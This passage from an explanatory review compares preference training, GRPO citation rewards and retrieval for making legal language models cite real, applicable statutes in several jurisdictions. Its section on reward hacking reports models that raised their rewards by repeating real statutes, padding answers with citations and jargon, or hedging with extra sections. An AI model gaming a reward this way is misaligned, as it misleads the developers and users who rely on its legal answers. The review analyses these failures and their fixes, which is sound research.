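The truthfulness of GLM4's legal advice, which a language model scored from 0 to 10, also rose, from 8.77 after SFT to 9.08 after HIPO, compared with 9.30 for GPT-4o. On LawBench, a separate Chinese benchmark, the final GLM4 model answered 63.0% of multiple-choice questions about cases correctly, up from 54.4% for the untrained model. SFT may account for some of that increase, and neither result measures citations. An existence check on the same answers, or their citation F1, would show whether the model names more of the right provisions or mainly recites more text.

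### Pairs made by corrupting real citations

Ovcharov built pairs without generating any answers. The preferred texts are the template sentences with citations from Ukrainian court decisions. To make each rejected text, a program altered a citation in one of four ways, chosen at random:

- Article swap: another article of the same code replaces the real one, for instance Article 130 of the Civil Code instead of Article 625.
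- Law swap: the article number stays but the code changes, for instance from the Civil Code to the Criminal Code.
- Hallucination: the article gets a number between 9000 and 9999 that does not exist in the code.
- Anachronism: a random article of another code replaces the real one. The name suggests a law from the wrong period, but the program ignores dates, so this is another form of law swap.

Ovcharov trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,795 pairs with DPO and LoRA. Training took about half an hour on an H100 graphics processor. Across three runs, the model gave the real citation the higher DPO score in 99.7% of 224 validation pairs, with at most one error per run.

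An earlier version of the paper called the graph of court citations "an effective algorithmic substitute for human oversight". Ovcharov has since withdrawn that claim, because surface cues reveal many of the answers. No Ukrainian code has an article numbered above 9000, so the model can reject about a quarter of the false texts by the length of the number alone. In about half the pairs, the named code doesn't fit the surrounding sentence. Accuracy passed 95% within 30 training steps, after fewer than 500 pairs, which is much too fast for the model to have learned which articles govern which disputes.

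The article swaps look harder because the code is right and the article usually exists. They make up about 56 of the validation pairs, and the model got nearly all of them right too. It may have picked the more familiar article number. A random replacement is usually an obscure article, so a model could do well this way without reading the facts.

The false citations in the training data also did not come from the model itself. A model that would never write "Article 9412" gains little from learning to avoid it, and the data may not include the mistakes the model does make. Ovcharov did not test whether training reduced false citations when the model wrote its own answers to open questions, so the experiment did not measure the hallucination rate.

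### Harder pairs

Ovcharov suggests deliberately difficult false citations, such as a neighbouring article in the same chapter or a provision no longer in force on the date of the decision. In the tenant's deposit example, the rejected answer could cite Section 58, the rule for business premises. It could also quote Section 31 but label it Section 32, or give the deadline from before an amendment. Telling these answers from the correct one requires knowledge of the law or a close reading of the question.

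Hard pairs need more checking than random swaps. A court may cite only one of two neighbouring articles when both apply, in which case the "false" text would contain a correct citation. The two texts in a hard pair are also nearly identical, and Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in such pairs. A likelihood term would therefore matter more here than for HIPO's pairs, in which the answers have different authors and differ throughout. SimPO would probably suit hard pairs poorly, because a single wrong number barely changes the average log-probability over 300 tokens.

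Hard pairs can also come from correcting the model's own errors. *VERDICT* (2026), a system that predicts court judgments, starts from a wrong prediction. A second model explains what is wrong with the reasoning, and the first model uses that explanation to try again. The new version becomes the preferred answer only if it passes a check for consistency with the statutes. Both answers then come from the same model, so style is less of a clue to which is preferred than in HIPO, where GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers.

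Real model answers can still contain surface cues. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The prompts contained legal passages, some of which lacked the answer. Another model labelled the 2,400 answers, which yielded 1,220 preference pairs. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer names the act that introduced an offence and the rejected answer names a different act.

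At first, DPO on these pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy at picking the better answer only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues traced the problem to length, because a refusal is much shorter than an unsupported answer, and a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. When they rewrote answers to make the lengths more equal, accuracy reached 81.8%. Adding pairs from outside the law then raised it to 84.9%.

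Some of this ability carried over to statutes from another country. On yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, DPO raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model had answered yes almost every time. Franzone and colleagues, like Ovcharov, tested only how the model chooses between two given answers, not what it writes itself.

Preference pairs can also teach a model when not to answer. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on two preference pairs for each of 1,918 Australian legal questions. In one pair, the prompt included the right source text, and the correct answer was preferred over a refusal. In the other, the prompt included text from an unrelated document, and the refusal was preferred.

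On 150 test questions, wrongful refusals fell from 53.2% to 1.5%, and correct refusals rose from 87.3% to 99.3%. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, the model gave fewer correct answers after SFT on "I don't know" answers. However, Maniyar and colleagues did not measure citations, and they picked the wrong texts at random, so the model could probably recognise them by the mismatch in topic alone. A tenant's question paired with the text of Section 58 would be a harder test, because that section also deals with the return of deposits.

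## Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct citations

DPO trains a model on which of two answers is better, but not on how much better it is. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses numerical scores, so an answer with one correct citation out of two can score higher than an answer with none. It suits citations because a program can check them against a list almost instantly, whereas judging legal reasoning usually takes a lawyer or a second language model.

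### From several answers to one update

A GRPO training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a score, called the reward.
3. The program converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

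Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = −Σᵢ Aᵢ · log π(yᵢ|q) + β · D

Here q is the question, yᵢ is the i-th answer, and π(yᵢ|q) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer should be. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes rewards based on formally verified law, explains that GRPO uses the group's average instead.

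GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes some of the time. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a model answering from memory names the right section 1% of the time, a group of ten answers has about a 10% chance of containing a correct one. If the prompt supplies ten sections, including the right one, and the model picks one at random, the chance rises to about 65%. A citation reward therefore provides a training signal on many more questions when the model receives statute text.

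### A reward for citing Thai law

Akarajaradwong and colleagues designed a reward of this kind for Thai law. Each prompt contains a question and up to ten statute sections, and each section carries an arbitrary number as a label. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then the labels of the sections it relies on. The citation reward has three parts, and an answer can earn each part only if it has passed the one before:

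- Format, up to 1 point: the answer has the required structure.
- Supplied sections, 0.5 points: the answer cites only sections from the prompt.
- Citation F1, up to 1 point: the cited sections match the reference provisions.

A separate reward covers the quality of the answer itself.

Suppose the tenant asks about the deposit again, and the reference provisions are Section 31, on the deadline, and Section 34, on what the landlord may deduct. The prompt also contains Section 58, the rule for business premises, but not Section 99. The table shows the citation rewards and advantages for a group of four answers.

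| Sections cited | Reward, preprint | Advantage | Reward, published version | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 34 | 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | +1.34 | 2.5 | +1.07 |
| 31 and 58 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | +0.45 | 2.0 | +0.53 |
| 58 | 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 | −0.45 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| 31 and 99 | 1 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.60 |

In the published version of *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025), an answer that cites any section outside the prompt loses its whole reward. In the preprint, such an answer keeps the point for its format. Both versions report the same results, so it is unclear which rule was used to train the models.

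As a side effect, the stricter rule can reinforce an irrelevant citation. An advantage applies to every token of an answer, so training on the second answer makes the irrelevant Section 58 more likely along with Section 31. Under the preprint's rule, the third answer makes Section 58 less likely again, but under the published rule, the third answer's reward is exactly average, so nothing in this group offsets the increase. Such effects should mostly average out over ten answers per question and thousands of questions.

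The reward also counts any section that is not in the prompt as a hallucinated citation and penalises it, even if the section is real and relevant. Because the model cites by label, the citation reward does not check the section numbers in the text of the answer. An answer can still earn the full citation reward if its text refers the tenant to "Section 13" but it lists the label of Section 31.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO compared

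Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained three models with 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5 and two versions of it further pretrained on Thai text, Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5. They applied SFT and GRPO separately to each model, using LoRA for both. During GRPO, the model wrote ten answers to each question. In the tests, a search program supplied ten sections per question, and each model answered every question three times with different random seeds.

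The main test set has 3,730 questions on 21 Thai financial laws, each with one reference section. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that 43% of these questions concern the Civil and Commercial Code. The second set has 50 official tax rulings, which average 2.6 reference sections each and have reference answers about eight times as long as those in the main set. The Revenue Code is among the training laws, so the rulings give the models a new kind of question but not an entirely new field of law.

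The table gives the average citation F1. The two GRPO columns differ in how the reward measures answer quality. One uses similarity in meaning to a reference answer, and the other uses a larger language model's evaluation.

| Model and test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO, similarity | GRPO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, main set | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Typhoon2, main set | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
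| OpenThaiGPT1.5, main set | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, tax | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Typhoon2, tax | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, tax | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the main set, GRPO roughly doubled the gain from SFT. It brought the small models level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on citations, where GPT-4o scored 0.71, but GPT-4o's answers still covered more of the reference answer and contradicted it less often.

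On the tax questions, SFT lowered citation F1 for all three models, by 16% to 54%. GRPO raised it for the two Thai-adapted models and lowered it for Qwen2.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and that the Thai-adapted models could already produce more of them. This fits how GRPO works, but 50 questions are weak evidence for it. Typhoon2's rise from 0.13 to 0.21 equals about four more questions with perfect citations, and Qwen2.5's drop equals about three fewer. Varying the random seed doesn't measure this uncertainty, since each run used the same questions and the same trained model.

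The comparison may also be unfair to SFT. The SFT run made three passes over the data, compared with one for GRPO, and used twice the learning rate. An SFT run with fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have done less damage on the tax questions, but the study doesn't include one.

A model can't earn credit for a section that the search program didn't give it, so the maximum score is 0.92 on the main set and 0.48 on tax. With one reference section per question, 0.92 presumably means that the program found the right section for 92% of the questions. OpenThaiGPT1.5, trained with the similarity reward, reached about three quarters of the maximum on the main set but only half of it on tax. GPT-4o scored 0.44 on tax, close to the maximum, so the small models lost many points there by choosing badly among the sections they had.

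The reward penalises a model for citing a section outside the prompt, but the study doesn't report how often this happened before or after training, so these figures don't include a hallucination rate.

### Why the answer needs a reward too

Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained more versions of OpenThaiGPT1.5 to see which parts of the reward mattered. In the table, coverage measures how much of the reference answer the model's answer includes, and consistency is the share of answers that don't contradict the reference answer. GPT-4o scored both.

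| Training | Citation F1, main set | Coverage, main set | Consistency, main set | Citation F1, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Citation reward only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Citation and similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Citation and judge | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Citation, similarity and judge | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Citation and similarity, citations before the answer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

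Training with only the citation reward improved the model's citations a lot but made its answers slightly worse. Surprisingly, adding a reward for the answer improved the citations further. This may be partly because, when all ten answers in a group cite the same sections, their citation rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The answers still differ in quality, so the model can learn from the second reward.

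Using both answer rewards worked less well than using either alone. Akarajaradwong and colleagues added the two without adjusting their weights and suspect that the rewards interfered with each other. Asking for the citations before the answer lowered citation F1 from 0.70 to 0.65. Writing the answer first may help the model work out which sections it needs, though the experiment doesn't test why the order matters.

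Training with the similarity reward, which comes from a small embedding model, took 104 GPU-hours and cost about $85. Training with the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, took 264 GPU-hours and cost $216, because the judge needed its own GPU. On the main set, the similarity reward did about as well as the judge, because answers closer in meaning to the reference tended to be better. On the tax questions, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found almost no relationship between similarity and quality.

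### What the citation reward cannot see

A cited section can be real, supplied and on the reference list without supporting what the answer says. In one example in the published version, a Thai state agency signs a funding agreement for a research project and asks whether it is exempt from stamp duty. Section 121 of the Revenue Code exempts government agencies unless they carry on commercial activities. OpenThaiGPT1.5, trained with the similarity reward, answered that the agency was exempt under Section 121. But the agency's activities were commercial, and the agreement is a taxable contract for work under Section 587 of the Civil and Commercial Code.

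If both sections are reference provisions, an answer that lists only Section 121 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its citation F1 is 0.67. It would earn 1 + 0.5 + 0.67 = 2.17 of the 2.5 points for citations, even though its conclusion is wrong. The model trained with the judge got this question right, but both models failed on a related question about a memorandum of understanding.

Citation F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose a question has one reference provision, and the model gives Sections 31 and 58 each a 50% chance of being correct. If it cites one of them, its expected F1 is 0.5. If it cites both, its F1 is 0.67 whichever is correct. Training with this reward therefore pushes the model to cite both sections, and the tenant then has to work out which one applies.

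The model also gets no practice at declining to cite. According to the published version, every training prompt contains the reference provisions along with similar but irrelevant ones. In use, the search program sometimes misses the right section, and the best response may then be to say that none of the supplied sections answers the question. But under this reward, an answer without citations gets an F1 of 0.

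Other developers have a language model judge the link between the law and the conclusion. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to give an answer 1 point if its statutes directly support the conclusion, 0.5 if they might, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) combines rewards for accuracy and format with a model's judgment of legal validity, which includes standards for citing law.

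Some evidence suggests that rewarding only the outcome is not enough. *LexReward* (2026) reports that GRPO with a rule-based reward improved final answers, but the legal basis for them stagnated or got worse. GRPO with a trained reward model beat SFT on every dimension measured. *JPO* (2026) rewards the whole chain from facts to statute, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases. It improved on SFT, but its performance fell when the model had to decide which findings belonged to which of several defendants.

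### Raising the reward without citing better law

A model can also learn to earn a reward in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Hu, Xiao and colleagues produced a clear case with Qwen3-8B and Chinese law. Their reward was a modified Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate (NHSR). Unlike the original, it accepts a partial quotation if the quoted words appear in the official text, and it gives 0 to an answer that cites nothing. They started from a model that had been through SFT and used this reward throughout GRPO.

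| Model | Authenticity reward | Score for applying the right provisions | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| GRPO, reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| GRPO, reward switched off when it stops helping | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

The model raised its reward by repeating real statutes. If an answer contains one real and one false citation, 50% of its citations are real. Citing the real statute nine times raises that share to 90% without removing the false citation.

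However, repetition probably explains only part of the increase in reward, because the model also seems to have written fewer false citations. Multiplying the average number of citations by the average failure rate gives roughly 1.5 false citations per answer before GRPO and 0.8 after it, a much smaller drop than the reward suggests. The score for applying the right provisions hardly changed.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues responded by limiting how long each auxiliary reward is used. They train with one at a time, alongside the main rewards for correct results, and regularly test the model on separate questions. If the best score has barely improved over several tests, the program switches the reward off, restores the best earlier version of the model and moves on to the next reward. This limited the repetition. A simpler fix would be to count each provision only once per answer. The Thai reward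 is also less easily exploited in this way, since padding an answer with irrelevant sections lowers its precision.

On the full benchmark, reinforcement learning added little after SFT. The score for applying the right provisions rose from 0.315 to 0.667 with SFT on data derived from court documents, and then to 0.689 with reinforcement learning. In the Thai study, GRPO clearly outperformed SFT on the main set, but the SFT there used a much smaller dataset. The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on how much good training data the developer already has.

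Rewards that count citations without checking them do far worse. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on American legal questions with a reward for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Citations rose about tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the answers became so long that they hit the length limit before reaching a "yes" or "no". In a separate check on the trained model, every case name the program could extract looked plausible in form, but the check did not establish whether the cases exist.

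Ordinary chatbot training may contain a weaker version of the same incentive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve open-weight models at different stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining, including SFT and preference training) to 56.7% after it. A preference model given only surface features of the citations favoured the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi notes that this doesn't prove the reward causes fabrication, since the models may be following instructions to give sources. The study also didn't cover statutes.

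### Rewards for models that search

In the Thai study, the prompt already contains the statute sections. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, used GRPO to train a model that has to find the relevant provisions itself. Their system, LegalSearch-R1, is based on Qwen2.5-7B and can search the web, open web pages and query a database of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. They trained it on 3,584 questions, 512 for each of seven tasks.

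An answer earns a reward of either 1 or 0. It gets 0 if its format is wrong, and otherwise the criterion for earning 1 depends on the task. When the model predicts the applicable article, its answer must match the reference exactly. When it recites an article as it stood in a given year, its answer must have a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.95. In legal consultations, a language model must approve both the answer and its legal basis.

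The table shows three of the seven tasks, each with 128 test questions. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered without searching. DeepPlanner is another search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same data, but with web search only.

| Model | Recite an article (ROUGE-L) | Predict the applicable article | Legal consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 36.4 | 68.8% | 14.8 |
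| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.3 | 78.1% | 43.0 |
| DeepPlanner | 54.0 | 75.0% | 20.3 |
| LegalSearch-R1 | 96.7 | 87.5% | 35.2 |

The near-perfect recitation comes largely from the database, since the model can copy an article once it finds it. The gain in choosing the applicable article is more informative but smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an untrained model answering from memory, got 85.2%, only three questions fewer than LegalSearch-R1. The main comparison also lacks an untrained model with the same tools, so it can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the database.

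An all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to collect partial credit. But a single wrong number barely lowers the ROUGE-L score of a long article, so a model that recites the article with the wrong deadline can still pass the 0.95 threshold and earn the full reward.

*Legal-R1* (2026) trains another search agent with SFT and then GRPO. On 769 questions about specific provisions, the agent's searches found the right provision 80.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for BM25, a standard keyword search. The gain is modest for a trained agent, though the right provision also ranked higher in the results.

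## Combining fine-tuning with retrieved statute text

A developer can use fine-tuning, retrieval or both. Finding out which produces the right citation requires testing all the combinations on the same questions. Asaria and colleagues ran such a test on Ontario tenancy law in June 2026, though with only 27 real questions.

### Four systems compared on Ontario law

All four systems use the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

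- Base: the model as released, answering from memory.
- SFT only: the model after LoRA training on questions paired with citations, also answering from memory.
- Retrieval only: the untrained model, with five or ten provisions in its prompt and an instruction to cite only from them.
- Both: a model trained to pick the right citation from retrieved provisions, using the same search program.

The search program combines BM25 keyword search with a small embedding model. The table also includes two runs that used larger, specialised models for the search. Recall is the share of questions for which the search found the right provision. A citation earns 1 point for the right section and subsection, and 0.5 if only the section is right. It counts as invented if neither the act nor its regulation contains the provision.

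| System | Provisions supplied | Recall | Citation score | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | – | 0 | 81% |
| SFT only | none | – | 0.148 | 14.8% |
| Retrieval only | 5 | 0.815 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Retrieval only | 10 | 0.889 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Both | 5 | 0.815 | 0.333 | 0% |
| Both | 10 | 0.889 | 0.481 | 0% |
| Retrieval only, larger search models | 10 | 0.852 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Both, larger search models | 10 | 0.852 | 0.37 | 0% |

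SFT alone taught the model what an Ontario citation looks like and removed most of the invented ones, but the model still usually cited the wrong sections. It scored 0.148, equivalent to four fully correct answers out of 27, while the untrained model with five retrieved provisions scored the equivalent of twelve. (The fine-tuned model's rate of invented citations is also 0.148, by coincidence.) A gap of eight questions is large even for such a small test, and it fits the earlier evidence that section numbers are hard to memorise.

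The test can't show whether training adds anything once the model has retrieval. The combined system scored 0.481 and retrieval alone scored 0.44, a difference of one question out of 27. Asaria and colleagues also chose the ten-provision setting because it scored best on these same questions, which inflates the 0.481. They acknowledge both problems. Even without that inflation, a score of 0.481 on 27 questions would be compatible with a true value from about 0.31 to 0.66.

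Across the other rows, training made no difference on average. With five provisions, the trained model did worse than the untrained one by the equivalent of three questions. With ten, it did better by the same amount, and with the larger search models the two did equally well. Asaria and colleagues suggest that training helps a model choose from a longer list of candidates, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

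They also tested the combined system on 150 generated questions, and it scored only 0.327. They think the real questions concentrate on a few often-used provisions that are easy to find, while the generated ones cover the whole act. The lower score is probably the better guide to how the system would handle an arbitrary question. A score for retrieval alone on those 150 questions would have shown much more clearly what training adds, but they don't report one.

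### Why the invented citations disappear

The zeros in the table come mostly from the design of the system. The prompt contains a set of provisions and an instruction to cite only those. The search program takes the provisions from the same list that the existence check uses, so a model that follows the instruction can't fail the check.

This works only if the model follows the instruction to cite only provisions in the prompt. The version that Asaria and colleagues trained on a larger dataset scored 0.444, and 3.7% of its citations were invented, so it presumably cited something from memory despite the instruction. A program that deletes every citation to a provision outside the prompt would guarantee that none remain.

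Allowing a model to cite only retrieved sections guarantees that the sections exist, but not that they apply to the question. If the search for the tenant's deposit question returns Section 58, on business premises, but misses Section 31, the model will probably cite Section 58. In the Ontario test, the search missed the right provision for three of the 27 questions, and the model cited one on a related topic instead. These were real sections, so they did not count as invented.

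Without such a restriction, retrieval reduces the number of invented citations but does not eliminate them. *Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the first large language models adapted to Chinese law, reports an early measurement. A fine-tuned version of the model answered 37 real questions about marriage law, with and without three retrieved articles in the prompt. Among the answers that mentioned any article, the share with a nonexistent one fell from 64.8% to 25.9% with retrieval, and the share with a wrong title or article number fell from 60.2% to 14.8%. (The paper's table has the wrong row labels, but the text makes clear which figures are which.)

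Commercial tools had similar problems a year later. The rates of 17% to 33% mentioned at the start come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024). They wrote more than 200 legal research queries, registered them before testing, and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other legal tools. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries.

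Magesh and colleagues count any response that contains false information or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement, so those hallucination rates cover more than false citations. Some of the errors were still invented provisions. Westlaw's tool, for example, described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be literally true while many answers were wrong, because a link can lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

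Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval is harder in law than in other fields. Search programs look for text similar to the query, but the closest match may come from another jurisdiction or period, or apply only under special conditions. A general rule may also appear so often in the training data that the model applies it even when the prompt contains an exception. Better search can help avoid text from the wrong jurisdiction, but a model that fails to apply the text in its prompt needs different training.

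### Recall and selection

Two things have to go right for a system with retrieval to cite the correct provision. The search has to find it, and the model has to choose it from the provisions supplied. Asaria and colleagues express this as a bound:

score ≤ recall × P(the model selects the right provision | the search found it)

If a model may cite only what is in its prompt, its chance of citing correctly can't exceed the search's recall, however good the model is. Let R be the recall, S the chance of a correct citation when the search found the provision, and M the chance when it didn't. The overall chance of a correct citation is R·S + (1 − R)·M. Under this restriction M is 0, so the overall chance is R·S, which can't exceed R because S can't be more than 1.

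For the combined system with ten provisions, R is 0.889 and the score is 0.481, so S is about 0.54. This is only a rough illustration, because the score includes half points, which makes 0.54 the average credit per question rather than a probability, and because Asaria and colleagues did not measure selection directly.

The system lost the equivalent of 14 out of 27 points. The search missed the right provision for three questions, so at least 11 points were lost on questions for which the model had the right provision in its prompt. Some of these losses are half points for a missing subsection. These figures suggest that selection is the larger problem, although Asaria and colleagues call missed retrievals the dominant error. With a perfect search and no change in selection, the score would rise only to about 0.54. To reach their target of 0.70 with the present search, the model would have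 to raise S to 0.79.

The same calculation can be made for each system with the standard search program:

| System | Provisions supplied | Recall | Implied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 5 | 0.815 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval only | 10 | 0.889 | 0.42 |
| Both | 5 | 0.815 | 0.41 |
| Both | 10 | 0.889 | 0.54 |

Supplying more provisions raises recall but gives the model more wrong provisions to choose from. The second effect was larger for the untrained model and the first was larger for the trained model, which led to the hypothesis that training helps with longer lists. But it is hard to see why a model trained to select provisions would do worse than an untrained one when given only five candidates, so chance is a simpler explanation for both differences.

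The Thai GRPO experiments provide better evidence that training can improve selection. Training raised one model's citation F1 from 0.43 to 0.70 on a far larger test. Huang and colleagues also found that the choice of training examples matters. Their model tended to quote every article it received, relevant or not. They trained one version on consultations with only the right articles, and another with irrelevant articles mixed in. Annotators found that 26.1% of the first version's answers made redundant use of irrelevant articles, nearly double the share for the second version.

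Redundant articles can change the advice a model gives. One user asked whether there is a duty to support a stepdaughter. Two of the supplied articles establish that duty, and a third concerns adoption by a stepparent. A model that used all three answered that the duty depended on whether the girl's biological parents had consented to an adoption.

### Training against retrieval on Chinese law

Hu and colleagues also compared their trained models with untrained models that had three retrieved statutes in the prompt. The trained models did better. The comparison used three measures of how closely an answer resembles the reference answer: BERTScore and two measures of word overlap, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

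| Model | METEOR | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, untrained | 0.285 | 0.710 | 0.150 |
| GLM4 9B, untrained, with retrieval | 0.295 | 0.717 | 0.182 |
| GLM4 9B after SFT | 0.329 | 0.744 | 0.304 |
| GLM4 9B after SFT and HIPO | 0.407 | 0.762 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 0.348 | 0.739 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.337 | 0.739 | 0.281 |

None of these measures tests whether a citation is correct, and a wrong section number barely lowers any of the scores. The trained models also had an advantage in wording because they learned from GPT-4-turbo, which drafted the civil-law reference answers.

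These scores are a poor guide to citation accuracy. After SFT, GLM4 had a much higher ROUGE-L score than the version with retrieval, yet 73% of the statutes it quoted failed the NHSR test. Hu and colleagues report no NHSR for any model with retrieval. A model that can copy a provision from its prompt might score far above the 38.4% of their best trained model, or below it if the model paraphrases the provision or the search returns the wrong one. The comparison therefore shows that training makes answers more like the reference answers, but not which method produces more accurate citations.

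The retrieval may also have been weak. Hu and colleagues suggest that the search often missed the relevant provisions, or that the supplied text conflicted with what the models had already learned. They did not try searching with a drafted statute, the method they had used to build their training data. They also did not give retrieved text to a trained model, so their study provides no evidence about combining fine-tuning with retrieval.

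### How legal training changes the use of search

In the Ontario study, a program always ran the search. When the model itself decides whether to search, fine-tuning can change how often it searches, for better or worse.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine models trained further on Thai or legal text with related models that lacked this training. The table shows the change in score on the ten-point bar exam scale when the models answered from memory, when the prompt contained the sections the court had relied on, and when they had a search tool.

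| Trained model | Compared with | From memory | Court's sections supplied | With search tool | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.83 | 2.9 → 4.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 17.6 → 16.6 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.86 | −0.58 | 2.9 → 0.0 |
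| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.59 | +0.63 | 10.3 → 16.1 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.20 | +0.58 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Pathumma 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.54 | +0.13 | +0.50 | 0.0 → 2.8 |
| THaLLE 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.14 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | Qwen3-8B | −0.22 | −0.67 | −0.09 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each of the five larger models with the model its developers started from. The base model of the four 8B models can't hold a conversation, so they compared those four with Qwen3-8B, which was trained from the same base. The 8B rows therefore compare two ways of training one base model and don't isolate the effect of adding Thai text.

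The larger models gained almost no knowledge of the law. Four of the five scored slightly lower from memory than the model each came from. SEA-LION 30B improved by half a point, but its citation F1 from memory was only 0.04, so it can't have learned many section numbers. Among the small models, Typhoon-S and Pathumma each scored about half a point higher than Qwen3-8B.

With the search tool, one of the two models trained for law improved and the other got worse. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched over 50% more often than its base and gained 0.63 points, and its rate of invented citations fell from 1.1% to zero. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped searching and lost 0.58 points, and its rate of invented citations rose from 6.7% to 19.4%.

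OpenThai 2.0 Legal may have become more careful when it answers from memory. It made no searches, so its 19.4% rate of invented citations in effect measures answers from memory. Its base model invents 53.0% of its citations when it answers from memory. A developer who tested both models only this way could conclude that training had reduced hallucinations. But a user with access to the search tool would get about three times as many invented citations from the trained model as from the base.

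Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that tool use matters more than Thai or legal training data. The figures support this for invented citations, but less clearly for answer quality. FlashX Legal gained almost as much when the court's sections were in its prompt, with nothing to search for, as when it used the tool. The same is true of SEA-LION 30B, which also searched more than its base model. OpenThai 2.0 Legal lost even more with the sections in its prompt than with the tool. Training probably changed how well these models apply a provision to the facts, and the change in searching may be only part of the explanation.

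None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. The developers had different aims and used different training data, and each model ran with its default settings and a prompt that may not have suited it. The two GLM models answered each item only once.

A model that stops searching after SFT has likely been trained only on finished answers, which teach it to answer immediately. Developers can avoid this by including searches in the training, as with the Chinese search agents in the previous section. They should also count how often the model searches before and after training, since a test in which it answers from memory can't reveal the problem.

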